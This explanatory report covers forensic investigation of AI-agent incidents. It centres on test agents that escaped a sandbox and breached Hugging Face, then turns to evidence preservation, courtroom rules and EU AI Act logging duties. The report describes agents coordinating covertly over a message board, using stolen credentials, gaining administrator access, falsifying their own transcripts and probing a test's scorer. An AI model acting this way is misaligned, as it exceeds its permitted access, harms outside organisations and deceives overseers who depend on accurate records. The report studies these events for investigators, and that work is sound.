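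That figure is a minimum because it counts only the actions Hugging Face recovered. OpenAI describes agents that reached Hugging Face by other routes, including directly through Artifactory, and the sandbox's logs would not normally contain those requests.

The reconstruction covered the commands in detail but initially did not identify who was behind them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model the system used. The disclosure considers a hijacked commercial model and a freely downloadable one, but does not mention the possibility that an AI company's own test had escaped.

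### How did the two companies discover that they had the same case?

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity around Artifactory. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

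On 20 July, they examined files from an account on a third-party storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had used this account to store stolen credentials and other material. Some of the credentials belonged to Hugging Face, so OpenAI got in touch again. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI asked for help to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI describes three matches between the two investigations:

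- **Credentials.** Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response to the breach.
- **A hostname.** The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **An account.** The same Organization 1 account had turned up there too.

The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since two unrelated intruders can steal the same password. OpenAI says only that this match made a common incident possible. Coincidence is a much less plausible explanation for an unrelated intruder also leaving traces of OpenAI's internal server and using the same storage account.

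Ordinary infrastructure records were enough to establish these matches, without a transcript or a tamper-evident log, because two companies had kept the records separately and neither could have made the other's agree with its own. OpenAI also had good reason to hope the connection was false, which makes its confirmation more credible.

### How complete were the transcripts?

When Wijk and colleagues arrived at OpenAI, they couldn't tell how much of the agents' activity they were seeing. The coverage measures that Nian and colleagues proposed require a count of what happened, and nobody had one. But many events were recorded in two places. For example, when an agent posted a message, the board should contain the message and the agent's transcript should contain the tool call that posted it.

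Wijk and colleagues used this to estimate coverage in three steps:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July.
2. For each message, they had an AI model search all the transcripts for the action that wrote it.
3. They took the share of messages found as an estimate of the share of board activity that the transcripts contained.

The investigators left files out of their sample of board entries. Of the 1.2 million entries, 1,048,169 were fragments of just 5,855 files, which agents had split up to fit the length limit, so a random sample of all entries would have consisted mostly of fragments.

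| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found a likely author, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

The search found an author for 99 of the 100 messages, so Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. It found the exact action for only 93, so they estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from just under 95% to almost 100% for the share of messages with a known author and from about 86% to 97% for the share with a known action.

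The same method had earlier exposed a serious gap in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they checked 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 such messages and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30%. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates from the first set, selected with a simple search for any agent that had accessed the message board.

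The fuller collection showed that "PHASEONE", a word that appears in many of the messages, was the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. The researchers had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They had also missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Nothing in the 285 transcripts indicated that most of the evidence was missing, so a reader could have found this out only from the board.

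Tracing also helped identify who wrote the messages. Agents chose their own names on the board, and nothing stopped one from posting under another's name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published public keys and signed a total of 429 messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so nearly all were unsigned. To attribute the unsigned messages, the researchers relied on the transcripts, which showed that a name usually belonged to the same agent throughout.

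### What can message tracing miss?

The estimate could miss agents that took part in the attack without posting on the board. The sample came from the board, and OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, so both accounts leave out agents that never used it. The estimate also gives more weight to agents that posted often. The 90% figure therefore describes coverage of activity on the board, and coverage of the attack itself could be higher or lower.

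OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, though the researchers' scans suggest that this was a small minority.

The method also assumes that the board is accurate. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory a week earlier and again on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages and never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board but cannot rule it out. The investigators could have checked for changes if an outside witness had stored a fingerprint of the board each hour.

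### What did the transcripts leave out?

**Times.** Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw time t₁ at step k₁ and time t₂ at step k₂, they dated a step k between them as

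t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:20 at step 60, the formula gives 10:10 for step 50. It treats every step as equally long, which is wrong when one command takes ten minutes and the next takes a second.

To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat understates the error in estimating unknown times, because known times tend to occur close together, where estimation is easiest. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

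The two published reports also date several of the same events.

| Event (times in UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July: an agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| 11 July: a Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| 11 July: an agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The times agree well, but Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the companies' timelines, so the two reports are not fully independent. The reports also differ on the first event, where Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14.

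Errors of this size hardly matter in the history of a days-long attack, but they could change the outcome of a smaller dispute. In the payment case, a two-minute error could put the approval and the change of bank details in the wrong order. About one in ten of the test predictions was off by a minute or more.

Most transcripts were missing some of their agent's activity. Some ended early. In three of the 100 traced cases, the message was posted between half an hour and three and a half hours after its likely author's transcript ended. Other gaps came from resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some messages posted under its own name. Wijk and colleagues estimate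 that resets erased 3–4% of what agents did after finding the board.

**False entries.** Agents had falsified tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the researchers found were small tests. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers, and neither OpenAI nor the researchers report whether they do. A recorder outside the agents' reach, like the one Dai and colleagues tested, would have provided a way to check.

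### Can investigators rely on AI analysts?

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens each, and Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, so no person could have read all the material. Both investigations therefore gave much of the work to AI models, and safety filters hindered both. When Hugging Face sent logs full of real attack commands to commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The company says the analysis then took hours instead of days.

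Wijk and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had to provide without the filters, and about $400,000 in free computing credit. Their main method was to have the model read every transcript in pieces and list the entries relevant to a particular question. They ran twelve such sweeps, then had further AI analysts summarise the results and read a selection of the entries themselves. One sweep looked for agents that had considered telling a human about the hacking. It returned ten hits, but only three to six were real, and the agent did not tell a human in any of those.

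The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Their analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, was often hard to follow, and did not always highlight what mattered. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

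GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to private code at Hugging Face and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. A summary like that could mislead an investigator even if every fact in it was correct.

The analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models under investigation. Other copies of it had cooperated in activity they recognised as out of bounds, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that their analysts lied to protect the agents. The researchers saw no instance of this, but were not confident they would have noticed one. Repeating the main sweeps with an unrelated model would have been a useful test, since the three models that Dai and colleagues used to read transcripts disagreed widely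 about which transcripts were suspicious. Hugging Face avoided the conflict of interest by using GLM-5.2, though an unrelated model can still make mistakes.

The coverage estimate has the same problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol also did the tracing. A wrong match between a message and an action would have made the transcripts look more complete than they were.

### What limits did OpenAI set?

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and the influence of the test. OpenAI limited the researchers' investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards, which agents had created during training in May, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of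 OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

Within that scope, OpenAI was fairly generous. It shared raw reasoning, made nine researchers available for questions, and invited Wijk and colleagues back twice when the data proved incomplete. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They had only OpenAI's word for several important facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that the investigators had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, the day OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory with an empty message board.

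OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and removed details of the container resets. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment. They acknowledge that being aware of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their claims.

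Their report is therefore much stronger evidence of how the agents behaved than of how OpenAI behaved. OpenAI selected the records in nearly every case, which a party in a lawsuit against the company would want to know.

### Which questions would better logs have answered?

Software could have recorded the answers to several of the open questions at the time.

| Open question | Record that would probably have answered it |
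|---|---|
| When did each action happen? | A time on every transcript entry |
| What did agents do in the periods that resets erased? | A copy of each entry, sent out of the container as the harness wrote it |
| Did anyone alter the message board before 20 July? | Regular fingerprints of the board in outside hands |
| Which tool results are genuine? | A second account from an independent recorder |
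| Why did many agents stop at the same moment on 12 July? | A log of when the harness stopped each run, and on whose instruction |

A turning point in the attack came at around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know which one, and OpenAI's list of key events does not include the stoppage.

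Motive is harder to establish, even with the models' full reasoning. Hugging Face inferred from its own logs that the agents aimed to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI, which holds the same transcripts, still emphasises the search for solutions.

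The transcripts also cannot establish whether anyone should be held legally responsible for the attack. Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A court would probably want to know what OpenAI's staff knew and intended, and the agents' records would do little to establish that.

Better logs would also not have fixed OpenAI's response to the warnings it did receive. By 26 May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and they correctly worked out that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it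 and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not appreciate the message board's significance at that point, and concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the 27 June alert had reached people who understood much of what was happening, and they let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

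## How is evidence preserved, and will a court accept it?

OpenAI's new rule on pausing limits the damage an agent can do, but a hasty pause can erase evidence. OpenClaw, for instance, deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when its logger starts, so an administrator who restarts the agent in response to a complaint could destroy the records an investigator needs to check the transcript.

Investigators have long had guides to handling digital evidence. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers finding, collecting and preserving it. NIST's Special Publication 800-86, from 2006, divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting, and fits it into the response to a security incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) observes that these guides already deal with short-lived data and custody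 but lack detail on the evidence peculiar to AI, such as prompts, retrieved documents, tool-call records and model weights.

### The first steps

For a suspected incident with an agent, the established method comes down to eight steps:

1. **Stop the agent from acting, but keep its state.** Responders can block its credentials or its route to the tools, then freeze the machine it runs on instead of restarting or deleting it. Nobody should ask the live agent to explain itself, because a new conversation can change its memory files.
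2. **Suspend deletion.** This includes expiry rules, log rotation and the routine overwriting of backups.
3. **Copy the shortest-lived data first.** Memory and running programs come before log files, and log files before archives.
4. **Request records from outsiders.** The bank, the mail host and the model provider each have their own deletion schedule, so the requests should go out on the first day.
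5. **Hash each item on acquisition.** Anyone can later check that the copy is unchanged.
6. **Record every transfer.**
7. **Work out how far each clock was off.**
8. **Analyse copies.** The originals stay sealed.

The second step depends on the company knowing what it logs. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes cases in which employees used AI tools without approval. Many times, Wityak's team asked for logs and the company replied three days later that it couldn't find them or had never stored them.

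Suspending deletion is often a legal duty too. In US federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If it loses them and they can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company.

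In the payment case, an employee of the manufacturer is among the suspects. The person who copies the logs should therefore not be the person who runs the agent.

### Which evidence disappears first?

Forensic examiners rank evidence by how quickly it disappears and call this ranking the order of volatility. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-layer order for AI systems. The table applies it to the disputed payment of 3 March, assuming that the supplier complained on 24 March.

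| Layer, most volatile first | Likely state on 24 March |
|---|---|
| Memory of the chips that ran the model | Gone; other requests overwrote it almost at once |
| The model's full input | Gone, unless the harness or a proxy saved it |
| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Gone, unless a recorder was running |
| The harness's working memory | Probably gone |
| Logs of requests and replies | Present if someone had switched logging on and the logs haven't expired |
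| The store of documents the agent could search | Present, but perhaps changed |
| Saved tool-call records and the agent's memory files | Present if the harness kept them; the memory files may have changed |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | With the provider, if it has kept that version |
| Training data and its history | With the developer |

The top four layers matter most if responders reach an agent while it is still acting. If a complaint arrives three weeks later, nothing in those layers is left to copy, and the investigator depends on whatever someone arranged to save beforehand.

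The order ranks types of evidence, so it can mislead about particular files. A log on disk is more durable than memory, but a busy firewall may overwrite its log within days. Wityak says firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to be the first evidence lost, although they often show most clearly what data left the company and when. A responder therefore also needs a list of actual expiry dates.

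Model providers' retention periods vary by product and contract, and providers change them. In 2025, OpenAI's documentation listed a usual limit of 30 days for logs kept to detect abuse of its programming interface. On that timetable, the provider's copy of the 3 March input would expire on 2 April, nine days after the supplier's complaint. Some business customers arrange for the provider to keep nothing, which protects their secrets but removes one of the few copies outside their control. Dai and colleagues found that a copy may be missing even when storage is on.

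### When stopping the agent destroys evidence

Responders want to prevent further harm and preserve evidence, and these aims can conflict. If the manufacturer's agent is still changing suppliers' bank details, every minute of delay could cost another $48,000. But cutting the power erases the computer's memory, including any part of the model's input that the harness never saved. Leaving the machine in use is also risky. Wityak warns that anything the user does on the device may overwrite evidence that exists only in memory.

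Repairs can damage evidence as much as a shutdown can. The manufacturer has to restore the supplier's correct account number, but if it does so before saving the altered database entry, it overwrites the evidence of what the agent entered. It must also revoke any stolen passwords, but it should first record which ones they were, since matching credentials helped OpenAI and Hugging Face discover that they were investigating the same attack.

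Often the best compromise is to cut off the agent's ability to act while leaving its computer running. Blocking it at the tool gateway takes seconds and leaves memory intact for copying. This works only if the gateway is the agent's sole route to the outside, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had several. When responders can't be sure that a block will hold, they should stop the agent at once, even though this loses evidence, and record what was lost and why. Special Publication 800-86 has the forensic analysts and the incident response team make this decision together, based on existing policy and the risk the incident poses. Under ISO/IEC 27037, people who handle evidence should similarly be able to justify their choices to an independent assessor.

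### Hashes, custody and clocks

A chain of custody documents who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. ISO/IEC 27037 calls for a unique identifier for each item, and for a record of who accessed it, when, where and why. It also requires an explanation of any unavoidable change. The record for the transcript of the 3 March run might begin like this.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Person | SHA-256 hash |
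|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March, 14:05 | Copied the transcript from the harness's server to a new drive | Manufacturer's security officer | c41e… |
| 24 March, 15:20 | Sealed the drive and gave it to an outside examiner | Security officer, examiner | No new calculation |
| 25 March, 09:10 | Made a working copy and recalculated the hash | Examiner | c41e… (match) |

The matching hashes show that nobody changed the file between the first copy and its delivery to the examiner. They don't show whether anyone changed it during the three weeks before that, when it was on the manufacturer's server. If an outside witness had stored the log's hash on 3 March, the examiner could check for changes during that period too.

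Some evidence changes too often for this method. The manufacturer's supplier database changes all day, so hashing it twice would give different results even if no one had tampered with it. The examiner has to export the relevant entries at a recorded time, save the query that produced them, and hash the export. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend the same for an agent's document store and settings, but concede that the export only captures data that keeps changing as it was at one moment. They list custody of such data among the field's unsolved problems.

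The examiner should also check whether the harness's clock was right. Comparing it with a reliable clock on 24 March would show its error that day, but it may have drifted since the payment. An event that two systems recorded on the day of the payment is better evidence. Suppose the harness logged the payment leaving at 10:47:00 and the bank logged it arriving at 10:44:58. If the bank's clock was right and the transfer took a second or two, the harness's clock was about two minutes fast, and the change of bank details logged at 10:41 happened at about 10:39. The examiner should apply this correction in the analysis and leave the original timestamps unchanged.

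### What if the investigator can't get the model?

An examiner with a seized disk can go back to it years later. With an AI model, the investigator often never holds the thing under investigation, and its owner may change it in the meantime. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore organise AI forensics by what the investigator can reach:

- **White-box access** means having the model's weights and training data. Usually only the developer has these.
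- **Grey-box access** means having the records of the model's use, such as prompts, logs and tool calls, but not the model. This is the usual position of a company that runs an agent on someone else's model.
- **Black-box access** means seeing only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour, unless the model's holder cooperates.

An invented case illustrates the difference. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks, then makes an unauthorised transaction.

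| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | White-box | Links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the training data | High |
| Financial firm | Grey-box | A suspect document in the assistant's store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

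The regulator also learns that the provider has updated the model. It can test the new version, but it would have to assume that it behaves like the old one. A version name doesn't reliably identify the system that was used, because the provider may change the system behind it without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings, documents and serving conditions that produced it. There is no standard way to obtain one.

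In the payment case, the manufacturer has grey-box access and the supplier has something close to black-box access. This difference may matter less than the framework suggests, because most of the dispute is about what happened. Good logs can establish facts such as which email arrived and which account number the agent entered, without access to the model. The weights become important if the investigator needs to know why the model acted on a suspicious email. But, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge, methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

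A party with good access to the evidence may also not be independent. In the invented case, the provider has the best access to the model but might prefer to blame the firm's documents, so a court may give the provider's "high confidence" finding less weight than it would get under the framework. The framework is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested it on a body of real investigations.

Evidence is easier to preserve if the operator runs the model on its own computers, because the responder can copy and hash the model file to establish its version. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined three popular programs for running models locally and recovered plain-text prompt histories and detailed logs of model use. One of the three, llama.cpp, has no standard installation folder, so an examiner may have to search the whole disk for its traces.

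### Admissibility, authenticity and weight

Suppose the dispute reaches a US federal court and the manufacturer offers its agent's log as evidence. The log is authentic if it is what the manufacturer claims, for instance the harness's log of 3 March. It is admissible if the judge or jury may consider it, which depends on authenticity, relevance and the rule against hearsay. Its weight is how much they believe it, and they may give no weight to a log that is both authentic and admissible.

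Four provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence do most of the work here.

| Rule | What the manufacturer must show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 901 | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is genuine | Whether its entries are true |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate that the system produces accurate results | Objections that this output is unreliable |
| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches its source, usually by comparing hashes | Whether the source was accurate or complete |
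| 803(6) | That someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time, and that the business made and kept such records routinely | Whether the source or method makes the record untrustworthy |

With the two certificates, the manufacturer does not have to bring a technician to court just to prove where the file came from. But it must notify the supplier so that the supplier can object.

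Rule 803(6) is an exception to the hearsay rule, which limits the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output. The rule is meant to let the other side cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a machine. Dai and colleagues use "hearsay" more broadly, for any record that only its own writer vouches for.

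But an agent's log also contains people's words. If the manufacturer offers the email to show what the agent had read, the hearsay rule doesn't apply, because the manufacturer isn't relying on the email being true. To use the email as proof that the supplier had changed banks, the manufacturer needs a hearsay exception or proof that the supplier sent it. The log entry in which an employee approved the change is also a human statement, and Rule 803(6) is the natural exception to use for it.

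Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a system's output by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considers the threshold for authenticity significantly lower than the one for reliability, so a court could find a system's output authentic but not reliable.

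### Proposed Rule 707

The committee has spent three years considering whether AI evidence needs its own rule. Its proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, when a party offers that output without an expert witness. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, as it would for an expert's testimony. A redraft from May 2026 adds that this showing ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system works.

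Most of an agent's log would probably fall outside the rule, because an entry recording a database update at 10:41 is not an opinion. An AI model's conclusion that an email was forged, or that someone altered a transcript, looks much more like one. Investigators now rely heavily on such analysis, as they did after the Hugging Face attack, and under this rule they would have to defend the model's methods as well as the logs it analyzed. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

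Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June, the committee that oversees the federal rules sent the proposal back for further study, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts who met the drafters on 15 October struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

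The drafters also have a possible rule on deepfakes in reserve. If the supplier alleged that someone had used AI to fabricate the email, it would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the email was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The mail server's copy would be valuable then. Only 15 of 931 judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

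### The Post Office Horizon cases

Courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it worked.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require a party using a computer's statement as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation, and the presumption that computers operate properly replaced it in 2000.

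The Post Office's prosecutions of subpostmasters, the people who ran its local branches, showed the danger. Its accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls in their accounts that did not exist. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. An Act of Parliament quashed such convictions in May 2024.

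A subpostmaster could in principle have rebutted the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that this takes evidence a person is unlikely to have without access to the computer system, and the Post Office controlled Horizon. The Post Office also spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. A supplier in dispute with an agent's operator would face the same imbalance on a smaller scale, because the operator holds the transcript, the settings and the harness.

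The problem is worse for older systems. Fewer than 30 further cases involve Capture, a system the Post Office used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office initially had no information about it. Campaigners had to piece together how it worked from people who came forward. One of those convicted has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting for the appeal.

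The presumption also fits agents badly for a technical reason. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, writes that computer scientists accept no general presumption that software is reliable. An agent's software can also work as its designers intended and still produce a misleading record, as SWE-agent did when it left out tool calls it had refused. Proving that the harness worked correctly would therefore not show that its transcript was complete.

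Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for views in early 2025 and suggested that any change should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but exclude material that a device merely records, such as emails. An agent's log contains both. The reform would cover the agent's conclusion that the supplier had changed banks, but not the supplier's email. It is unclear from the ministry's examples whether it would cover the harness's entry "update successful".

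In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have required prosecutors to show that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A later version would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. By the March debate, peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, and one complained that this left the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could make a case without proper access to the system. The same debate included a request for matching changes in civil cases, where a dispute over a supplier's payment would probably be heard.

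### Does a hash chain make a log legally sufficient?

None of the rules above requires a hash chain for admission, and courts accept ordinary business records without one. A hash chain also isn't enough on its own to get a log admitted, although sellers of logging software sometimes describe hash-chained logs as "court-ready".

A hash chain is most useful for authenticity. If an outside witness has held the latest hash since 3 March, the manufacturer can answer the charge that someone rewrote the log after the complaint. Rule 902(14) also relies on hashes, but it lets the manufacturer prove that the exhibit in court matches the file on its server. A single hash of an ordinary text file is enough for that. If an employee altered the file on 10 March and the examiner copied it on 24 March, the copy would still match the altered file.

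A chain doesn't help if the entries were false from the start, as Horizon's were. If the Post Office had chained and witnessed every Horizon entry, it would have had strong proof that nobody had altered the figures since Horizon produced them, but the figures would still have been wrong. A subpostmaster needed access to the system and a second record of the money to show that the figures were wrong.

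## What do laws and standards require?

The rules of evidence apply to whatever records a company has, while other laws determine whether it had to keep any. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require logs for some agents, but only ordinary ones. Older rules for brokers, drug makers and hospitals already cover records that an agent creates or changes, and the brokers' rule comes closest to a forensic standard. None of these laws requires an outside witness or an independent recorder.

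### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes between the provider of an AI system, which develops it and puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it at work. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both. Three provisions cover the logs of systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

- **Article 12** is a design rule. The system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
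- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep those logs, to the extent that it controls them.
- **Article 26(6)** requires the same of the deployer.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, sets a different period. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law requires. Six months, like Microsoft's 180-day limit, may be too short for a diverted payment that is discovered only in the annual accounts.

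Both articles cover only the logs that a company controls. If a vendor hosts the agent's harness and the manufacturer sees only a dashboard, the vendor has to keep most of the logs. Neither article covers records held by the bank or by a company that supplies one of the agent's tools, although these records are often the best check on the operator's account.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces the legal text, lists three purposes for the logs. They must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. Settling a dispute with an outsider is not among them.

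The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant. An agent that screens job applicants could therefore comply without storing the model's full input, if the provider can argue that the three purposes don't require it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs don't capture.

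Article 12 also does not require logs to be tamper-evident. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might read this as covering an intruder who edits the log, but Article 15 would be hard to apply to an operator that edits its own log. A provider can therefore meet Article 12 with an ordinary audit trail that nobody outside the company can check.

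### When is an agent high-risk?

Whether an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on its intended purpose, and acting by itself isn't enough to make it so. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways an agent can qualify. The first is that it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second is that its intended use is on the list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, education, public benefits and policing.

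Applied to some typical agents, these tests probably give the following results.

| Agent | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Pays invoices and updates suppliers' bank details | Not high-risk |
| Merges code into a company's repository | Not high-risk |
| Ranks job applicants and rejects some of them | High-risk, through Annex III |
| Decides whether a person is creditworthy enough for a loan | High-risk, through Annex III |
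| Adjusts the dose from an insulin pump | High-risk, through product safety |

An Annex III system can avoid being classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

The Act's test doesn't depend on how much money could be lost. The Act may not require logging for an agent that could send $48,000, or even $48 million, to a fraudster, but it probably does for one that sorts applications for a part-time job.

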